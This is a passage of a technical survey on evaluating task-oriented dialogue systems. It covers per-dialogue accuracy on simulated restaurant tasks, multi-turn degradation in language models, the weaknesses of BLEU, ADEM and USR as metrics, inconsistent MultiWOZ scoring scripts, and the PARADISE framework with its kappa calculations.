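Bordes and colleagues reported per-response accuracy, the share of replies and API calls that are correct, and per-dialogue accuracy, the share of conversations in which every reply and API call is correct. If each reply has the same probability $p$ of being correct, and errors are independent, a conversation with $n$ replies is entirely correct with probability $p^n$. The table compares this prediction with the results for the basic memory network, using the average number of replies in each task as $n$.

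| Task | Replies per dialogue | Per-response accuracy | Predicted per-dialogue accuracy | Reported per-dialogue accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Issuing API calls | 7 | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| 2. Updating API calls | 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3. Displaying options | 10 | 74.9% | 5.6% | 2.0% |
| 4. Providing extra information | 4 | 59.5% | 12.5% | 3.0% |
| 5. Full dialogues | 18 | 96.1% | 49% | 49.4% |
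| 6. Challenge data | 8 | 41.1% | 0.08% | 0% |

On full dialogues, an error rate of about 4% per reply leaves half the conversations with at least one mistake. On the challenge data, the formula predicts about one perfect conversation among the 1,117 tested, and the network produced none.

The prediction fails for displaying options because the errors are spread unevenly. The network could make the API calls but could not reliably offer the results in order of rating, and every conversation in this task requires that. Suppose seven of the ten replies are routine and always right, while the other three name a restaurant and are right 16% of the time. Per-response accuracy is still about 75%, but only 0.4% of conversations are perfect.

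$p^n$ generally overestimates per-dialogue accuracy when some replies within a conversation are harder than others, and underestimates it when some whole conversations are harder than others. The close match on full dialogues is partly luck. For a variant of the network with 93.4% per-response accuracy, $p^n$ predicts that 29% of those dialogues would be correct, but only 19.7% were. Evaluators therefore have to measure both per-response and per-dialogue accuracy, because they cannot calculate one from the other.

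Per-dialogue accuracy also does not measure the share of users who would have got a table. The test is corpus-based, so neither the system nor the user can correct a mistake, and a wrong greeting counts as much as a wrong restaurant.

### Ranking, fixed order and other valid replies

As in the movie tasks, the system chooses from a list. For the simulated tasks, the list's 4,212 entries are every reply and API call in the training, validation and test data, so the right answer is always among them. Choosing from this list also prevents the system from inventing a phone number, which a system that writes its own replies could do. *An End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog System with a Generative Natural Language Response Generation* (2018) applied the tasks to a system that generates its replies. It also reworded five user utterances in one dialogue to test whether the system could handle phrasing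 that was not in its training data.

The simulated language is very regular. *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020), a thesis that used the tasks as a controlled environment, describes even the full dialogues as having minimal surface variation. Bordes and colleagues knew that hand-written rules could score 100% on all five simulated tasks, and intended the tasks to show what learning methods could and could not do. On the real challenge data, their rule-based system got 33.3% of replies right, compared with 41.1% for the memory network.

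A good score on the simulated tasks may not carry over to real users. Bordes and colleagues also tested most of the systems on chats between users and human operators at a restaurant booking service. They counted an answer as correct if the right reply ranked in the top ten, because many of the 11,482 candidates meant the same thing. The memory network still scored only 16.7%. The learned and text-matching methods ranked in much the same order as on the simulated tasks, which the researchers took as evidence that the simulation is a useful proxy. But the rule-based system came first on the simulated tasks and lost to the memory network on the challenge data, so the simulated ranking is not reliable for comparing different kinds of system.

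A more serious problem is that the simulated clerk always asks for missing details in the order cuisine, location, party size, price. A system that asks about price before location is marked wrong, although no customer would mind. *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog with Multiple Answers* (Rajendran, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2018) rewrote the full dialogues to remove this restriction. In the new version, the clerk can ask in any order, several restaurants can have the same rating, and the scoring accepts any valid next reply.

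The best ordinary memory network that Rajendran and colleagues tested got 81.5% of the original full dialogues completely right. On the new version, with the same number of training conversations, it got 30.3%, even though the marking was more lenient. The high score on the original tasks had depended on every clerk behaving identically. Part of the drop comes from having only 1,000 varied conversations to train on, because the network reached 63.9% when trained on all 11,000 or so. Rajendran and colleagues also designed a training method for the new version, which raised the score from 30.3% to 47.3%.

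Researchers could list all the valid replies here only because a program had written the conversations.

By this time, learned systems had solved several of the original tasks. Variants of the memory network in the 2017 paper got every dialogue right in the tasks on issuing calls, updating calls and providing information, though no single variant did so on all three. Hybrid Code Networks, which combine a neural network with hand-written rules, later beat the memory network on the full dialogues and the challenge data. A perfect score on any of the simulated tasks shows very little about a modern system.

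### Problems split over several turns

The movie and restaurant tasks require a particular reply at every turn. Another approach lets the system reply freely and checks only whether it solves the whole problem. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took problems that already had checkable answers and split each into pieces, called shards, for a simulated user to reveal one at a time.

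One of their examples is a school maths problem. The user begins, "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" In later turns the user explains that Jay is preparing for a fight with his sister, can make 20 snowballs an hour, and wants 60. The user mentions last that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before this last detail will say three hours. It then has to change its answer to five, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

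The researchers did this for about 600 tasks of six kinds: writing Python functions, database queries and API calls, solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It was given all the pieces and selected which to reveal next, so it could answer a question with the relevant detail. It also identified any attempted answer in each of the tested model's replies, and the original benchmark's checker then scored that answer. A manual review of several hundred conversations found that errors in these components disadvantaged the tested model in fewer than 2% of them.

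Each of the 15 models also received the problem in two single-message versions, the original and a bullet list of all the pieces. The bullet list was included to check whether rewording the problem had lost information. Scores on it averaged 95% of those on the original, so rewording explains little of what follows.

When the same pieces arrived over several turns, scores averaged 61% of the original. The largest models lost about as much as small ones. On writing API calls, the task closest to a booking agent's work, Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct 97.8% of the time with the full instruction and 36.3% with the split one. GPT-4.1 fell from 91.7% to 70.7% on maths.

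Laban and colleagues ran each problem ten times and divided the loss into two parts. Aptitude is a model's 90th-percentile score on a problem, roughly how well it does on a good run. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. On average, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, so the models could often still solve a problem but no longer did so consistently.

This division is crude for tasks marked only as right or wrong. If a model goes from solving a problem every time to solving it six times in ten, its 90th percentile score stays at 100 and its 10th percentile score drops to 0, so the whole loss counts as unreliability. The average score is easier to interpret for such tasks.

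Setting the models' randomness to its minimum did not solve the problem. GPT-4o's unreliability fell to 2.8 points on complete instructions but stayed at about 30 on split ones. A warning in the system prompt that the conversation might be underspecified did not solve it either, improving results by about one point.

Repeating the request helped more. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% when the instructions were split across messages. Adding a final message that restated every piece and asked the model to try again raised the score to 76.6%, still well short of the 90.9% it achieved when the same list was the only message. That final message contained everything the model needed, so the earlier conversation must have lowered its score.

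Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) state in the version they presented at the ICLR conference that a model may attempt an answer at every turn and gets credit for its best one, even if that answer was a lucky early guess or memorised from a public benchmark. This rule is too generous for an agent that acts on its answers, because a wrong booking stays in the database even if the agent later makes the correct one. The researchers call the experiment a stress test, not a measurement of natural conversation.

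### Newer models and objections

The drop has persisted in newer models. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers and rearranged the pieces into a logical order. GPT-5.2 averaged 91% with full instructions and 48.5% with split ones. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before answering, fell from 94.7% to 60.8%.

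But Liu and colleagues dispute what the test measures. The simulated user does not object when the model assumes something wrong, whereas a real person who saw "three hours" might well reply that Jay was forgetting the melting. They also regard an early guess as a sensible response by a model trained to be helpful. They think the models are misreading what the user wants, not losing ability. To test this, they added a second model that rewrote the whole conversation as one complete request before the first model answered. Scores rose by 20 to 24 points.

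The complaint about the user is fair, so the size of the drop in real conversations is hard to guess. Laban and colleagues believe their figures underestimate it, since real users also give up or leave things out, but users who correct mistakes would make the drop smaller. The argument about ability is less convincing. Liu and colleagues say that the conversation lacks information the model would need, but the user has revealed every piece by the last turn, which is why the rewriting works. An evaluator of a dialogue system wants to test, among other things, whether the system can combine those pieces.

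In September 2026, Li, Li and colleagues removed the generous scoring and marked only the final answer (*What If LLMs Ate Their Words*). Averaged across the six kinds of task, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, and the other three models lost between 19 and 22. GPT-4o lost 19.3 points here and about 28 in the original experiment, so the size of the drop depends considerably on the set-up.

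Li and colleagues then tested how much a model's own earlier replies contributed to the problem. They replaced each reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by 22 points for API calls, with all five models improving, but fell by 13 for Python functions, presumably because earlier drafts of a program are useful. An evaluator who finds that an agent makes worse calls late in a conversation could try the same substitution to see whether the agent's earlier replies are the cause.

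Rewording can matter more in systems that search for documents before answering. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the drop with and without such a search, but traced part of it to splitting the question. Breaking a question into conversational pieces can lead the search to different documents, even when the meaning is the same. Evaluators of these systems need the bullet-list comparison as much as the original one.

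Developers can also train models for this kind of test, so a high score may partly reflect practice on the format. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) reports an improvement from 62.6% to 75.1% after training models on problems with gradually more pieces and rewarding them for holding back when they could not yet answer.

### When the user changes the request

The split problems only add information, whereas real users also change their minds, as in the restaurant booking. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) describes a way to include such changes while keeping the known answer. The simulated user may reveal, revise or switch tasks, but by the last turn wants exactly what the original problem required, so the original checker still applies. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) requires each revision to make clear what replaces what,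 change only one requirement, and leave a task with a checkable result.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, tested eight recent models on 125 problems of this kind. The models got 58% to 64% of problems fully right when given the final request in one message, but 18% to 26% after long conversations with many revised and withdrawn requirements. About a third of the problems are captions and summaries that count as right only with a perfect score, which helps to explain why even the single-message scores are low.

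To check whether length alone lowered the scores, the researchers put the whole request in the first turn and followed it with as many neutral messages as the revised conversations had. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.734, compared with 0.778 for a single message and 0.469 with revisions, so the extra turns alone had little effect. This comparison doesn't test the effect of revealing a request gradually, because the model had the whole request from the start.

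The researchers also gave one model, Qwen3.5-122B, a separate component that listed the requirements currently in force, much as a state tracker would but in ordinary language. This raised the model's average score on conversations of medium difficulty from 0.367 to 0.467. Replacing the component's list with the correct one raised the score to 0.549, still far below the model's score when it was given only the final request.

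## Comparing replies with human-written ones

When evaluators cannot list the right answers in advance, they have often compared the system's reply with the one a person gave at the same point in a recorded conversation. A program scores how similar the system's reply is to the human one, called the reference. The method needs no dialogue state and costs almost nothing to run. Similarity to a reference was the most common kind of automated measure in the research surveyed by *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020), but it is a poor guide to a reply's quality.

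### BLEU on a single reply

The best-known similarity measure is BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues designed for machine translation in 2002. It counts the n-grams, or sequences of $n$ words, that a reply shares with the reference. The precision $P_n$ is the share of the reply's n-grams that also occur in the reference. For a reply of $C$ words and a reference of $R$ words,

$$\text{BLEU-}N = b\left(\prod_{n=1}^{N}P_n\right)^{1/N} \qquad b=\min\left(1,\,e^{1-R/C}\right)$$

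The factor $b$ is a brevity penalty. Without it, a system could score well by writing only a word or two. $N$ is usually 4, and papers often multiply the result by 100.

In an invented example, a user changes the time of a Friday booking for four people from seven o'clock to eight. The reference reply is "I have booked a table for four at eight on Friday."

| System's reply | Single words matched | Word pairs matched | Brevity penalty | BLEU-2 |
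|---|---|---|---|---|
| Done, your reservation is now for 20:00. | 1 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0.56 | 0 |
| I have booked a table for four at seven on Friday. | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 | 1 | 0.85 |

The first reply is correct but scores zero because it shares only the word "for" with the reference. The second gives the wrong time but scores 0.85, or 0.74 under BLEU-4.

BLEU's designers meant it for whole test sets, preferably with several references per sentence. It also suits translation better than dialogue, because the source sentence largely fixes what a translation can say, while a conversation leaves the next speaker much more freedom. In the original translation work, BLEU's scores for five systems had a correlation of 0.99 with human judgements.

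### How well BLEU agrees with people

In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) tested whether such measures work for dialogue. They took 20 casual conversations from Twitter and 20 technical ones from an Ubuntu help forum, and collected five possible next replies for each: one drawn at random, three chosen or written by different models, and one written by a person. Twenty-five computer science volunteers rated the replies from 1 to 5, and the researchers excluded two whose ratings agreed poorly with the others'.

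The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Compared with human ratings | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR, which also matches synonyms and word stems | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE, based on the longest shared sequence of words | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Average of word embeddings | 0.23 | −0.14 |
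| One half of the raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

None of the automatic measures had a statistically significant correlation with human ratings on Ubuntu. The raters agreed closely, so disagreement about what makes a good reply does not explain the weak correlations.

Word embeddings represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. Measures based on them were meant to give credit to good replies worded differently from the human-written reference, but they could also score a bad reply highly. In one Twitter exchange, someone says they have never felt sadder, and the proposed reply is "i'm just so happy for you". The embedding measures scored it highly, probably because "happy" is close to "welcome", a word in the reference.

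Even the modest correlation for BLEU on Twitter came largely from the speaker markers that began every utterance. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, removed these markers and recalculated the correlations. BLEU-2's correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.065, and no word-overlap measure still had a significant one. The sample of 100 replies was too small to rule out a weak relationship, but on a new set of 4,104 rated replies the correlation was only 0.039.

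Both datasets contain open conversation. Liu and colleagues expected BLEU to do better on narrower tasks, though they had no data to confirm this. If a component only has to phrase an instruction such as "offer this restaurant and give its phone number", there are far fewer good sentences it could produce. More references also help, but nobody can collect every acceptable reply.

### Learned measures

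Lowe and colleagues tried to learn a better measure from human ratings. Their model, ADEM, converts the conversation, the reference and the system's reply into vectors $\mathbf{c}$, $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{s}$, and calculates

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\mathbf{c}\cdot M\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{r}\cdot N\mathbf{s} - \alpha\right)$$

The first term compares the reply with the conversation, and the second with the reference. Training adjusts the matrices $M$ and $N$ to bring the scores close to crowd workers' ratings from 1 to 5, and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ put the scores on that scale. On Twitter replies held back for testing, ADEM's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the ratings, far above BLEU's. ADEM also ranked four sources of replies, one of them human, in almost the same order as people did.

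But evaluators usually want to score a new system. When Lowe and colleagues left one source out of the training data and tested ADEM on that source's replies, the correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.22.

In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed that ADEM could not distinguish good replies from nonsense. They altered human-written Twitter replies that people had rated at least 4 out of 5 on average.

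| Reply | Mean ADEM score |
|---|---|
| Original human reply | 2.75 |
| The same words in reverse order | 2.75 |
| The same words jumbled | 2.73 |
| The preceding conversation repeated back | 3.03 |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 |

The last reply, used regardless of the conversation, scored higher than the genuine one 87% of the time. Sai and colleagues also searched a database of 470,000 tweets for replies that ADEM would score highly. People gave the replies they found an average score of 1.9.

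Part of the problem is ADEM's scoring formula. For a given conversation and reference, the score is a linear function of the reply's vector. If two good replies both score 4, any reply whose vector lies halfway between theirs must also score 4, however bad it is. The training also penalised large errors heavily, which Lowe and colleagues thought had led ADEM to give scores near the average.

Other researchers dropped the reference. *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) uses RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words. One part of the measure tests fluency by hiding each word of the reply in turn and computing the probability the model assigns to it. Another part, trained to tell real replies from random ones, estimates whether the reply fits the conversation and any fact it should draw on. A regression fitted to human ratings combines the parts into one score.

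USR's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.42 and 0.47 on two sets of chat replies. METEOR, the best of the measures that compare words, reached 0.34 and 0.25, while individual raters correlated with each other at 0.72 and 0.66 on average. Mehri and Eskenazi also showed that a system could easily exploit simple word-overlap measures. A "reply" made up of the ten most common words and punctuation marks in one dataset scored 25.6 on F-1, one such measure, 3.6 points higher than a trained model.

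Mehri and Eskenazi recommended USR for choosing between versions of a system during development, but not for claiming that one system is better than another. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) later supported that caution by comparing 23 measures on ten datasets. USR's correlation with human ratings was only 0.06 on replies from a different collection of everyday conversations. It was 0.02 on whole conversations with newer chatbots, although USR was designed for single replies.

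Yeh and colleagues also found that word overlap worked better on replies from weak systems than on those from stronger ones. A reply full of irrelevant words is easy to detect, but choosing between two fluent replies requires understanding the conversation. Results from the weaker systems of that period are therefore weak evidence of how these measures would perform on current language models.

These learned measures are now mainly of historical interest. For open conversation, evaluators have largely replaced them with large language models as judges, which can follow written criteria without training on a rated dataset. For task-oriented dialogue, evaluators can check whether the user got what they wanted, and MultiWOZ has long included a limited version of that check.

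### How MultiWOZ scores a system

In *MultiWOZ*, Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018) had one crowd worker play a tourist and another a clerk with access to a database. The tourist followed instructions, such as to find a four-star hotel in the centre with free wifi, book it for three people, and then find a restaurant in the same area. The clerk entered the tourist's requirements in a search form, which provided the first state labels. The researchers reserved 1,000 conversations for testing.

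The usual test goes as follows:

1. The system reads the recorded conversation up to the clerk's next turn. It predicts the state and writes a reply with placeholders instead of details, such as "[restaurant_name] is nice. The number is [restaurant_phone]."
2. When a reply contains a placeholder for a venue's name or a train's identifier, the scoring program searches the database with the system's predicted state. It records what it finds as the system's offer.
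3. After the last turn, the program compares the latest offer in each domain with the user's goal. Inform is the share of conversations in which every offer fits.
4. Success is the share in which every offer fits and the system also produced a placeholder for every piece of information the user wanted.
5. BLEU compares the replies with the clerk's, after a program has put placeholders in those too.

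Many papers report a combined score, BLEU + 0.5 × (Inform + Success), so one extra point of BLEU raises it as much as two extra points of Success.

The second step is a problem for a system with no explicit state. Suppose a user wants a cheap Italian restaurant in the centre, and two systems both write the reply in step 1. The first predicted "Italian, centre, cheap" and the second "Indian, centre, cheap". Their replies are identical and get the same BLEU score, but the first system passes Inform and the second fails, solely because their predicted states differ.

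*ESAinsTOD* (2026) describes its evaluation as "fully end-to-end" because the system has to use its own predicted states rather than correct ones supplied to it. It calculates Inform by querying the database with those predicted states. As it stands, this evaluation cannot score a language model that only writes replies, even if the model recommends the right restaurant by name. An evaluator could look up that name in the database and compare the restaurant with the user's goal without any state from the system, but the placeholder format removes the name.

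Placeholders also hide invented details. A system gets credit for writing "[restaurant_phone]" no matter where it would get the actual number, so the test can't detect a wrong one.

### Thirteen systems under one script

In *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, Nekvinda and Dušek (2021) examined how researchers had applied this procedure. They collected or regenerated the outputs of 13 systems, seven of which predicted the state and six of which received the correct one.

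Each team processed the clerk's replies in its own way and calculated BLEU against the result. The processed replies used five styles of placeholder. In one, a sentence about a café begins "[attraction_name] has a free entrance fee". In another, it begins "[value_name] has a [value_price] entrance fee", and a third labels the café's name as an address. Among the reference replies that contained any placeholder, only 17.52% were identical in every version.

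Changing the style of the references moved a system's BLEU score by up to about two points, enough to reorder the systems. With references in AuGPT's style, AuGPT scored 17.0, UBAR 16.7 and DAMD 15.8. With references in DAMD's style, AuGPT scored 16.5, below the other two at 17.9 and 16.9.

Teams also disagreed about what counts as a suitable offer. Suppose a user wants a cheap Italian restaurant in the centre, but the system searches without the price requirement and finds ten restaurants, four of them cheap. Some scripts pick one result at random, so the system passes 40% of the time. Others require only that at least one result fit the user's goal, so it always passes. A stricter rule requires every result to fit, so it always fails.

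Nekvinda and Dušek rescored all the systems with one script and the strict rule. The table shows seven of them, along with the clerks' replies and the correct states.

| System | Inform, reported | Inform, common script | Success, reported | Success, common script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMD | 76.3 | 57.9 | 60.4 | 47.6 |
| UBAR | 95.7 | 83.4 | 81.8 | 70.3 |
| SOLOIST | 85.5 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
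| AuGPT | 91.4 | 76.6 | 72.9 | 60.5 |
| UniConv (given the correct state) | 84.7 | 66.7 | 76.3 | 58.7 |
| SFN (given the correct state) | 82.7 | 93.4 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| LAVA (given the correct state) | 97.5 | 95.9 | 94.8 | 93.5 |
| Human clerks | – | 93.7 | – | 90.9 |

In the published figures, UBAR beat SOLOIST by almost nine points on Success, but under the common script SOLOIST was two points ahead. UBAR's original evaluation had used some of the correct answers. DAMD's score may have fallen partly because Nekvinda and Dušek had to retrain it, but when they rescored the same outputs under lenient rules, Inform rose from 57.9 to 73.7, close to the published 76.3. The lenient rules had hidden DAMD's state-tracking errors in the published score.

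LAVA scored higher than the human clerks on both measures, but its test replies contained only 708 distinct three-word sequences, compared with 25,212 in the clerks' replies. It also had the lowest BLEU score of the 13 systems. The three least varied systems, including LAVA, were all trained with reinforcement learning. A system can evidently get a very high Success score with a small stock of sentences that contain the right placeholders.

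Of the 1,000 test goals, 174 also appeared in the training or validation data, as did every slot value in the test set. In principle, a system could score well by memorising the whole database, even if it couldn't handle an unfamiliar restaurant.

Nekvinda and Dušek released a standard script that removes the differences in scoring, but the user's side of the conversation is still recorded in advance.

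### What replaying a recording leaves out

During a replay, the system's replies never change what the user says next. In the usual set-up, the clerk's original reply replaces the system's before the next turn, which removes any mistake the system made from the conversation. Some evaluations keep the system's reply, but the user's next turn is still the recorded one.

Replaying can also penalise a good system. Suppose the clerk recommended a restaurant at the second turn and the user accepted it at the third. If a system asks about parking first and leaves its recommendation for later, the recorded user still moves on to the booking at the third turn. Nekvinda and Dušek point out that the system in practice has to name a venue at the same turn as the clerk did.

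Cheng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?*, tested dialogue systems with recorded user turns and with a simulated user that responded to what the system said. With the simulated user, MTTOD's Success score rose from 85.4% to 91.0%, but UBAR overtook it to rank first. After the researchers trained a dialogue system and the simulated user together, Inform and Success reached nearly 98%, though the system and simulated user may simply have learned to suit each other.

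Takanobu and colleagues had found the opposite for two older systems, DAMD and Sequicity, which did worse in live conversations than on recordings. The simulated users differed, so the studies are not directly comparable, but both effects are plausible. A replay can help a weak system because the recorded conversation continues as if the system had made no mistakes. It can also lower a stronger system's score for handling the conversation differently from the recording. The replayed score alone does not show which effect is larger.

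Cheng and colleagues also found that 4,686 of MTTOD's 7,372 replies had a BLEU score below 1 out of 100, even though the average was 19.47. They took this as a sign that the system often followed a different but possibly reasonable course from the clerk's. That may be partly true, but BLEU-4 is close to zero for any reply that shares no four-word sequence with the reference, so many of these replies may have differed only in wording.

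### What the scores are still good for

Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019), in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*, want an evaluation method to be automatic and repeatable, to agree with human judgement, to distinguish between systems and to explain the differences. Corpus-based scores are automatic and, with a fixed script, repeatable, so they are useful for comparing two versions of one system during development. If BLEU halves from one version to the next, something has probably broken, such as the formatting of the replies. If Inform falls while BLEU stays the same, the developer should look at the predicted states. A small improvement over another team's published score is much weaker evidence, unless both teams used the same script and data and released their outputs.

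Researchers were still using MultiWOZ in 2025 and 2026. *ESAinsTOD* and *DarwinTOD* both report the traditional combined score. On MultiWOZ 2.1, a corrected edition of the data, the best version of *DarwinTOD* reached 99.6% on Inform and 94.2% on Success, but only 20.3 on BLEU. An Inform score that close to 100% leaves almost no room to measure further progress, and the low BLEU score does not show that the replies were poor. *Collaborative and Proactive Management of Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) leaves out BLEU and averages Inform and Success, because it evaluates whether the system completes the task.

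Other evaluations keep the users' goals but discard the recorded replies. *MAC* (2025) takes its goals from MultiWOZ 2.4 and uses a language model to judge each conversation, which counts as successful only if the system has met all the user's constraints by the end. Because both the system and the judge can vary between runs, *MAC* repeats each experiment five times and reports the average and best success rates.

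## PARADISE: scoring success, cost and satisfaction together

Testing a system by replaying a recorded conversation penalises it for taking a different but sensible route. Developers of spoken dialogue systems faced a similar problem in the 1990s, and *PARADISE* (PARAdigm for DIalogue System Evaluation; Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) proposed a way to avoid it. The evaluator runs live conversations, checks what information had been exchanged by the end, and measures the time and corrections this took. The users' own ratings then determine how much weight each measure gets.

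### The reference-answer method

The older method compared each of the system's answers with a correct one. *Beyond Class A* (Hirschman, Dahl and colleagues, 1990) describes how a US research programme applied it to questions about air travel. The first trial covered only "class A" questions, which make sense without earlier conversation and have a definite answer in the database. Of 774 questions in the training data, 63% were class A. Another 19% depended on context, and 17% had no answer in the database.

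Hirschman and colleagues wanted to score whole conversations. In one of their examples, a user asks for flights from Atlanta to Denver before eleven, and the system wrongly finds none. The user then says, "Show me the cheapest one," which the system can't do because its earlier mistake left it with no flights to choose from. They proposed giving the system the correct question and the correct list of flights after every turn, so that mistakes would not carry over to the next. They would also accept any of several answers to an ambiguous question, and expect a fixed code when the database had no answer.

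Standard MultiWOZ tests similarly replace the system's reply with the clerk's. Both methods assume that the evaluator knows what the system should say at each point. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Interactive Dialogue Systems*, Walker and colleagues object that one system may answer a question with a summary, another with a clarifying question and a third with a list of results, so a single set of reference answers cannot score all three.

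### Two train agents

Evaluators could already compare such systems on other measures, including how often callers got what they wanted. Danieli and Gerbino (1995), in *Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system*, compared two versions of a telephone service for Italian train times in this way. Walker and colleagues call the two versions agents A and B.

Agent A confirms what the caller said with yes-or-no questions. If it misrecognises "Torino" as "Trento", it asks whether the caller wants to go from Trento to Milano. Agent B includes the check in its next question, for example by asking what time the caller wants to leave Merano. If the city is wrong, the caller has to notice and say so. Recognition errors were frequent, because the speech recogniser got only 52% of words right in the first trial and 60% in the second.

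| | Trial 1, A | Trial 1, B | Trial 2, A | Trial 2, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls in which the caller got the information | 77.6% | 51.0% | 96.6% | 83.3% |
| Average turns | 20 | 11 | 21 | 11 |
| Average length | 5 min 15 s | 3 min 20 s | 5 min 9 s | 2 min 59 s |
| Share of turns spent on corrections | 10.0% | 27.0% | 9.5% | 15.0% |

The first trial used 20 people who had never tried a computerised telephone service, and the second used 15 of the laboratory's own staff. Agent A succeeded more often in both, but its calls had nearly twice as many turns. Some of the extra turns came from questions about fares and other services, which A answered and B did not, rather than from confirmation.

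Danieli and Gerbino concluded that A was more robust. But their measures gave no way to tell whether callers would prefer A's reliability or B's speed. The PARADISE procedure is meant to settle this kind of question:

1. Write a set of tasks and, for each one, a key listing the information that should change hands.
2. Have people carry out the tasks with each system and rate their satisfaction afterwards.
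3. Compare what each conversation conveyed with the key, and calculate success.
4. Count the costs, such as length and corrections.
5. Use regression to find out how strongly success and each cost predict satisfaction.
6. Apply the resulting weights to compare the systems.

### The attribute value matrix

The key is an attribute value matrix (AVM), a list of the attributes to be exchanged and their possible values. Walker and colleagues illustrate it with a timetable reduced to rush-hour trains between four cities. The last column gives the key for one task, in which the caller wants an evening train from Torino to Milano.

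| Attribute | Possible values | Who has to find it out | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure city | Milano, Roma, Torino, Trento | agent | Torino |
| Arrival city | Milano, Roma, Torino, Trento | agent | Milano |
| Part of day | morning, evening | agent | evening |
| Departure time | 6 am, 8 am, 6 pm, 8 pm | caller | 8 pm |

The paper gives a sample call for each agent. Agent A's call takes 23 utterances, including several to clear up the confusion with Trento, and agent B's takes 10. By the end, both calls have conveyed the same four values, so both match the key and get the same score for success. PARADISE counts agent A's extra utterances as costs.

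State-tracking tests, by contrast, score every turn. In the earlier restaurant example, the tracker that mistook "seven" for "eleven" and later corrected the error had a joint goal accuracy of only 40%. PARADISE would count that conversation as a complete success, though the few correction utterances would lower its score. The tracker that missed the last-minute change to eight o'clock had higher joint goal accuracy, but under PARADISE its conversation would fail on one attribute.

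The matrix can also describe tasks other than looking up information. For a service that also sells tickets, Walker and colleagues add an attribute for the type of request, with the values "reserve" and "purchase". Their matrix for a system that helps people repair an electronic circuit has six attributes, including the type of fault, whether the user has corrected it, and whether the circuit then works.

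### Calculating kappa

To score an agent over many calls, the evaluator counts how often each value in the key ended up as each value in the conversation. The result is a confusion matrix. Walker and colleagues invented one for 100 calls with each agent, based loosely on Danieli and Gerbino's results. This is the part for agent A's departure cities:

| Conveyed in the call | Key: Milano | Key: Roma | Key: Torino | Key: Trento |
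|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milano | **22** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Roma | 0 | **29** | 0 | 0 |
| Torino | 4 | 0 | **16** | 4 |
| Trento | 1 | 1 | 5 | **11** |
| A value of another attribute | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 25 | 15 |

The bold figures count the correct results. Of the 25 callers who were supposed to leave from Torino, five ended up with Trento as their departure city. The figures exclude mistakes that the caller and the agent corrected during the call.

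Some matches would happen by luck, more often when an attribute has only two possible values than when it has twenty. The kappa coefficient, $\kappa$, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P(A)-P(E)}{1-P(E)} \qquad P(A)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_{ii} \qquad P(E)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{t_i}{T}\right)^2$$

$P(A)$ is the share of values that match the key. $M_{ii}$ is the number of matches for value $i$, $t_i$ is the number of times value $i$ occurs in the keys, and $T$ is the total number of values. $P(E)$ estimates the share that would match if an agent guessed each value as often as it occurs in the keys. A $\kappa$ of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

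With four attributes and 100 calls, $T$ is 400. Squaring the 14 column totals and adding them up gives 12,700, so $P(E) = 12{,}700/400^2 = 0.079$ for both agents. Agent A conveyed 318 of the 400 values correctly and agent B 236:

$$\kappa_A=\frac{0.795-0.079}{1-0.079}=0.777 \qquad\qquad \kappa_B=\frac{0.59-0.079}{1-0.079}=0.555$$

These figures are somewhat flattering, as Walker and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Putting all the attributes in one matrix treats the agent as if it might guess "evening" when it needs a city, which makes lucky matches look rarer than they are. They suggest that an evaluator could calculate $\kappa$ for each attribute and take the average. Doing that with their figures gives:

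| Attribute | $P(E)$ | A: correct | A: $\kappa$ | B: correct | B: $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure city | 0.265 | 78% | 0.70 | 51% | 0.33 |
| Arrival city | 0.255 | 77% | 0.69 | 60% | 0.46 |
| Part of day | 0.50 | 85% | 0.70 | 74% | 0.48 |
| Departure time | 0.25 | 78% | 0.71 | 51% | 0.35 |
| Average | | 79.5% | 0.70 | 59% | 0.41 |

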